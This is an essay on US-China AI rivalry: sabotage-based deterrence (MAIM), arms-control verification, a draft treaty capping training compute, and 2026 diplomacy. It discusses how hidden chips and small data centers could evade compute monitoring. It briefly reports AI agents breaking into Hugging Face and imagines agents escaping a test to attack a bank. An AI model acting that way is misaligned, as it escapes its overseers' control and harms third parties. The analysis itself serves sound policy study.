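Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is stronger when a state's own choice affects its rival's. They think racing makes a rival more likely to race, partly by convincing it that it has to. Suppose the rival would hold back with 80 percent probability if the state held back, but only 30 percent if the state raced. If the value of racing alone is 3, holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Restraint is now better, as long as the rival can see it and is willing to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

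### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

If superintelligence would bring dominance, rivals have a strong reason to prevent anyone from building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this incentive into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. A power might begin by covertly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centers. A government that expected sabotage would have little to gain from starting such a project.

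MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it relies on striking before a rival finishes its project, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They hope it would delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. In the meantime, they want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage and to escalate gradually. Their clearest red line is a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without people.

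For MAIM to work, a state has to recognize a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could do this. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more and leave no visible trace. A country buying chips for a national cloud service could look as if it were racing. Espionage could also make matters worse, because a government can't easily tell whether a spy has come to monitor its model or to steal it.

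False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 percent of large projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of them but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only 32 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids (0.045/0.14), so a state that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times in three.

David Abecassis thinks the move from automated research to superintelligence could take days or weeks. In their reply to him, Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect it to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal.

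Critics also question whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, pointing out that frontier AI depends on expensive data centers too large and hot to hide easily, companies with lax security, and a fragile supply of chips. Wildeford and Delaney answer that a country can rebuild a data center, protect it underground, or spread training over several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could slow AI down but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the largest data centers unnecessary.

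A RAND critique by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raises a further problem. If the penalty for racing is losing the project, a state loses about as much by giving it up voluntarily. Let V be the value of success, c the cost of the attempt and q the chance that sabotage stops it. A state should try if

(1 − q)V > c

If V is 100 and c is 5, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is at least 95 percent likely to work. If the state also expects sabotage to bring another 50 in losses from a wider conflict, 63 percent is enough. The threat therefore deters much better when it could lead to war, but a war would also hurt the state making the threat.

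Hendrycks and Khoja think their system would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it continued anyway. These are real benefits, though they fall well short of preventing superintelligence.

Escalation would be hard to contain. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would be a bluff. They also expect problems with red lines, because AI improves in small steps and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can survive some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a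 destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with one, even though the exact threshold is unclear.

That comparison is only partly convincing. Almost everyone would recognize the collapse of a power grid as an attack, whereas companies already use AI in their research and could gradually shift to doing it without people. Fearon's argument is also in some tension with the case for MAIM. China has less reason to risk war by attacking American data centers if its nuclear weapons would still protect it from an American superintelligence. If they would not, it has a much stronger reason to attack and very little time to do so.

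If the threat of sabotage is credible and sabotage is likely to work, racing for dominance is irrational, because a rival will stop the project or start a war over it. The threat won't restrain a government that thinks its rival is bluffing. If both sides know sabotage would fail, a state that is behind can protect itself only by catching up, getting an agreement, or relying on its nuclear weapons.

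### What leaders believe

Governments will have to act before anyone knows whether superintelligence brings dominance. Mueller therefore thinks that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for war and peace than what it can actually do. His main concern is preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt or delay a rival's progress before that rival becomes too dangerous. The methods range from missile strikes to assassinating researchers. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that an American company was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might feel much the same desperation that led Japan's leaders into a disastrous war in 1941.

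A simple threshold shows how much depends on belief. Let L be what a state expects to lose if its rival gains dominance, K what an attack would cost it, s the chance that the attack works, and p the chance that the rival is really about to succeed. The state should attack if p is above

K/(s × L)

Suppose K is 20, L is 100 and the attack is certain to work. The threshold is then 20 percent, so an alarm that is 32 percent likely to be real would be enough to start an attack. If the state thinks it would lose only 50 by coming second, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and it waits despite the same alarm. Lowering the chance that an attack would work from 100 to 50 percent also raises the threshold to 40 percent, which is why protecting data centers can make both sides safer.

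There is some evidence that people reason this way. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise is weaker evidence than a real crisis, but Chinese officials with the same belief might well give similar advice.

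Mueller also considers that China might not want to attack. It might let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and use them more effectively. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If they think this way, an American lead is less likely to provoke them, but also less valuable.

If rivals do feel threatened, American threats to respond in kind may not stop them. A state that is losing the race could willingly sacrifice its own AI program to destroy a better one. Punishment would then have to go beyond AI, which raises the risk of a larger war, and it would be hard to justify if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. Mueller thinks better protection, backup facilities and ways to trace attacks would help without seeming very threatening. But MAIM requires a country to leave its AI industry exposed to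 reassure a rival, which it can't do while making that industry as safe as possible from attack.

He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. American officials would find this difficult, because companies that want investment have good reason to make the largest claims and usually get more attention.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a policy that doesn't depend on who wins. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. A country that could withstand a rival's new capabilities would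 have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race. But resilience against another state's AI would not stop a domestic company from losing control of its own AI.

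## Whether limits on AI could be checked and enforced

A country can make itself more resilient on its own, but an agreed limit on AI helps only if its rivals also comply. The United States and China might both prefer a pause but still refuse one because neither could tell whether the other had stopped. Verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, could remove that obstacle, but states have seldom accepted much of it.

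Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states expect each other to cheat, is incomplete. A state that is keeping its word could prove it by letting the other side inspect, so they ask why states so often refuse.

### When inspections are dangerous

One explanation for why states fail to agree on arms limits is that inspectors see too much. Someone who visits a military base to check for banned missiles also learns what else is there and how an enemy could attack it. Monitoring has to be close enough to catch cheating, or the other side won't sign. But if it exposes too many weaknesses, the other side may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. For some weapons, no level of monitoring avoids both problems, so states keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

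Their model also indicates how good the monitoring must be. Let a be the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and m the chance that monitoring catches it if it hasn't succeeded yet. Let S be the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and G what a successful cheater gains compared with one who gets caught. Leaving out the cost of the program, a state will comply if

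(a + m(1 − a)) × S ≥ a × G

Suppose S is 10 and G is 40. If a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to catch it at least 33 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 75 percent. A technology that a cheater can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

In the model, the two sides can always reach a deal without perfect monitoring if inspections reveal nothing useful. Real inspections often reveal a lot. Between the world wars, the naval treaties needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on bombers would have needed inspectors, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks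 of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Iraq's secrecy had worse consequences. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein went on obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

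Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off can't explain all of that spending, since some governments, such as Germany's and Japan's in the 1930s, armed because they wanted to expand. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of which limits rivals accept once they want some.

### AI in the "dead zone"

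The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this hinders cooperation. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. States may therefore be unable to tell an AI weapon from a commercial product, let alone distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, as Jervis wanted.

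Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it occupies a few distinctive buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency can check a power plant without learning much about the country's army. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the owner's plans for it. These are a company's most valuable secrets, and some of the army's too if it uses the same model.

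Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in their military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and design them so that people can follow how the systems reach decisions. Auditors would check these measures. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept similar rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and denied India sensitive technology until 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

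Policy has separated civilian and military technology before. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles much like space rockets, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground. Silos protected the missiles from attack, so both militaries had reason to build them anyway. A watermark has no such military benefit, and a government that wanted to deceive its rivals could leave it out. The cartel would make declared systems easier to recognize, but secret ones would remain almost as hard to find.

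The cartel also works only if any secret lead would be short and bring limited advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. These conditions may not hold, so the proposal suits ordinary military AI better than a race for superintelligence.

A treaty limited to superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman find more promising, would avoid part of the problem because inspectors would not have to distinguish military from commercial AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easy to spot, but the ban might have hurt their economies too much. A ban on training more capable AI would likewise give up civilian benefits to make checking easier.

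### How earlier limits fared

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors could have entered any country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, objected to the inspections and insisted on its veto. No inspections took place under the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Soviet objection to inspections fits the trade-off, but Stalin had already ordered a crash program and might have refused any deal that left only the Americans knowing how to build a bomb.

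The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles, so each side could still retaliate after an attack. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 paper, shows that the Nixon administration also hoped to gain an advantage from the treaty. Each country monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite monitoring was possible because defensive missiles needed fixed launch sites and enormous radars. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, as the terms allowed, because it wanted to build missile defenses.

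Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. A new round of talks produced a narrower plan in which inspectors would watch the exits of one missile plant, using a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary.

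Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes the INF Treaty and two other East-West treaties as abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty's transparency process in 2023.

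The Biological Weapons Convention, which is still in force, has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose its biodefense work and its companies' secrets without catching determined cheats.

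Limits on missile defenses were easier to check than limits on biological weapons, because missile defenses needed structures that satellites could see, while a biological weapons program could fit inside laboratories that looked much like those making vaccines. Which case AI resembles more depends mainly on how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

### A proposed ban on building superintelligence

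The most detailed plan for stopping an AI race relies on that computing power. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the treaty and bring in nearly every other country.

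One proposal would cap the total number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model at 10^24, a one followed by 24 zeros. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The cap is strict enough to rule out training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

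Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put them in monitored data centers. Outside those centers, nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

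The treaty would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to cut the computing power needed for the same performance to about a third each year, the rate Carlsmith cites, and add that a single breakthrough can bring two years of progress at once. At the average rate, about four years of research would let a permitted model match one that needs 10^26 operations today. They think governments could monitor the relevant researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and spies, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

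Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project by other means. This is close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues propose, except that states would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden.

The plan would give up benefits from better AI, cause losses for industry and investors, and end the American lead. Secrets might leak through inspections, and governments could misuse the powers to track researchers and chips, though Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would create a greater risk of tyranny. The restrictions might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to agree to the plan now, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

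### Frontier models that need less computing power

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives governments reason to doubt limits based on computing power alone. Better algorithms have driven most recent progress, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish making the same point. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 misses some highly capable models, and since June Anthropic has wanted regulators to use 10^25 for large developers.

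These figures don't directly undermine the proposed treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26. But they do mean that a cheater could reach the frontier with fewer chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a hidden site would need roughly this long:

| Operations used in training | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
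|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 months | 8 years | 500 years |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 10 months | 50 years |
| 10^24 | 3 days | 1 month | 5 years |

By these estimates the cap of 16 chips is fairly safe for now, but a site with 10,000 chips poses a greater risk. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s use, but may miss smaller ones. So a project near that size might train a model on the scale of a recent Claude in less than a year.

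*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 operations. A cheater would also need Anthropic's methods, which McCandlish believes are more efficient than its competitors'. A cheater could steal them, so better security at AI companies would help enforce a treaty as well as protect trade secrets.

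Algorithms themselves take computing power to discover, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If labor stayed the same, cutting research computing power by 90 percent would slow algorithmic progress to about 35 percent of its former pace. Limits on chips can therefore slow algorithmic progress too, but a secret project could still make some with a modest number of chips.

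### What outsiders can still see

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could do the first two even if dangerous systems came to need much less computing power. In a known data center, inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, rerun a sample of the declared work or, if they still have doubts, switch the chips off. Measuring power from outside a chip shares some of the INF sensor's appeal because it could reveal banned training without revealing the model.

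New chips are easy to track at the source. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips. One Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and three companies make the special memory. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks such bottlenecks, pointing out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. But China was trying to get around those controls, whereas an agreement it supported could put inspectors in the factories of both sides' suppliers.

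Hidden chips are the weak point in checking and enforcing limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Half a percent of the total would fill ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, but better algorithms would make it more useful each year.

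Companies could also disclose how they use the chips they have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job, classify it and let an independent auditor check the totals. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on making its AI more capable. Larsen and Dean would cap that share at 15 percent, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. By the formula above, this cut would roughly halve the pace of progress. It is hard to decide which jobs count as making AI more capable, because much safety research also does so.

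Some checking may happen without a treaty. Anthropic already reports how it allocates computing power, and it promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

Another approach is to limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would cross each limit only once they could better understand and monitor their systems. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would account for better algorithms. But Kaplan notes that the measure omits reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Satellites also cannot measure loss, so rivals would need access to the model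 or a tester they trusted.

That access raises the problem of secrets again, even when a company has invited the evaluator in. Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. This resembles a remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest, in which a trusted third party reveals only whether a state is complying. Such an arrangement would be harder to make between the United States and China, because each would suspect the inspectors of spying for the other, as Saddam suspected inspectors of spying, with some reason.

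### How much checking is enough

In a trust dilemma, monitoring only has to raise a state's confidence in its rival to the point where holding back becomes the better choice. Let x be the chance the state gives, before any inspection, that its rival will cheat, and m the chance that inspectors would catch the cheating in time. If they find nothing, its confidence that the rival is complying becomes

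(1 − x)/(1 − mx)

The earlier examples put the confidence needed at 35, 87 or 99 percent, rising as losing became worse. Each level requires very different monitoring.

| Confidence needed | Required chance of detection if cheating seemed 50 percent likely | Required chance if cheating seemed 80 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | No checks needed | 54 percent |
| 87 percent | 85 percent | 96 percent |
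| 99 percent | 99 percent | 99.7 percent |

At Katzke and Futerman's threshold of 11 percent, a state would need no checks even if it thought there was an 80 percent chance of cheating. But if a secret project could bring permanent domination, even inspectors who caught 95 percent of cheaters would not reassure a very suspicious government.

Monitoring can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to deter cheating as well as reassure states. In the earlier worked example with a disaster cost of 3, a state gained 0.4 by racing alone and lost 0.6 if both raced. If its rival would respond to detected cheating by racing too, soon enough to catch up, the state can expect to lose by cheating when the chance of detection is above 40 percent.

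Timing therefore matters as much as the odds of detection. A treaty with a low limit gives inspectors more time, because a cheater has further to go before reaching a dangerous system. That is an argument for acting before models become more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that a country breaking their treaty openly might need little time, since it would still have its data centers.

### After a violation

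Detecting violations achieves little if nobody acts on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. The Krasnoyarsk radar is evidence against it, because American pressure helped get the radar removed and the ABM Treaty survived. An analysis in War on the Rocks likewise concludes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals can reach agreements even in tense times.

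For AI, a five-year argument would be far too long. Two governments could agree that if one refused an inspection, the other could resume development within days. This threat works only if the other government would carry it out. In the worked example, once the loss from disaster exceeded 17, a state preferred to keep pausing even while its rival raced. A government that feared disaster this much would need a different penalty, but sabotaging a nuclear power's data centers could start a war.

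Cutting off the supply of advanced chips would be safer, and the small number of suppliers makes it feasible. But it would work slowly against a country with a large stockpile, and Washington can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell to China. If Washington relaxed some export controls as part of an agreement, it could threaten to reimpose them.

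## What the United States and China have done so far

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI that would need inspectors or penalties. But their policies, public statements and meetings allow a rough test of the realist and coordination-oriented views.

### What each view leads us to expect

If anarchy compels states to race, we would expect both governments to speed up frontier AI and refuse to limit it, whoever is in office. We would also expect each to try to keep chips and research from the other. They might still set up a hotline or work together against terrorists, because neither step would weaken one country relative to the other. Warnings about losing control of AI would probably change little, since each government would suspect the other of using them to gain time.

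Supporters of coordination think more depends on what governments believe. They expect a government that doubts superintelligence is possible not to race for it, and one that comes to fear losing control of AI to want to talk to its rival. The two rivals might then report accidents and compare safety tests long before they accept limits.

Policy may also follow domestic interests. American policy should then be inconsistent, because AI companies, chip makers and security officials want different things.

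### American policy since 2024

The commission that called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI only advises Congress. Its report shows that the idea had official supporters, but not that the government had adopted it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, is better evidence. It makes global dominance in AI a national goal and proposes cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centers and power plants, and selling American AI to allies. It leaves development to private companies and does not propose a government project to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The plan is slight evidence against that, since it also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models for national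 security risks.

Other American decisions don't look much like racing. In early 2025 the government's cost-cutting office, DOGE, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, these included most of the federal employees working on AI. The administration also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide the country's survival would be unlikely to let its companies sell a rival the chips to build it.

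Defenders of the sales argue that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would make the sales part of a strategy for winning. But the policy has changed direction. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in China, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had voiced between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions. This looks more like disagreement within a government than a policy forced on it by the international system.

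### The appeal for a slowdown in September 2026

In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning spread quickly, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. On September 12 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the agreements with China that Amodei had in mind, from the easiest to the hardest. The two countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Last, they could set a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself. Amodei argued that slowing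 from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

However, Amodei's comparison with missiles doesn't solve Grieco's problem of relative gains. If both countries halved their pace, China would need twice as long to reach today's American level, so Beijing would object. If only the most advanced models had to slow down, China could catch up, so Washington would object.

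Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. None of this obliged any company to slow down by itself. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

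That is closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurance would make no difference. If the companies mean what they say, a government that could provide assurance would solve much of the problem. They may not entirely mean it, since a company that wanted to keep racing would lose nothing by calling for a slowdown it didn't expect to happen. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell that week, which gave investors a reason to dislike the idea.

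Both governments rejected the appeal on September 14. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress." A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper AI governance.

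*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many in China took the appeal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay self-serving and noted that it appeared as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. Amodei had given such readers some reason for suspicion by repeating his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Realists would have predicted this reaction, but people might also react this way to a proposal from a commercial competitor. A government proposal that offered China some benefit might have been better received.

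### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Ten days after rejecting a slowdown, the two leaders discussed AI in Washington. Their officials had raised it at trade talks shortly before. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the discussion at the trade talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had previously met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

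At the end of Xi's September 23 to 25 visit, the United States and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communications between their militaries. They did not agree to slow AI development or to limit what either country could build.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026," and China's State Council said "in November 2026." The White House also called the subject "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text, like Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to artificial intelligence. The two governments agreed only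 to talk about AI, but an American headline about a "super intelligence dialogue" could easily give the impression that they had begun negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

An incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked, and a prompt warning could persuade them otherwise. But the announcement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*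 (2026).

Each side had ideas for the November dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to do so. These proposals overlap a good deal, and exchanging testing methods would be a small version of the safety cooperation that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

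It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue on schedule. On November 24, a commentary from Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next round as due that month (财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." But neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

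The idea has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, covers much more than nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it. Both governments give up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders want a machine to start a war without them. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

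The leaders still disagreed about wider rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes (2026), in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Around the same time, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about the agreement on November 16, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

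### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China plainly wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but a country can pursue that goal without racing the United States to superintelligence.

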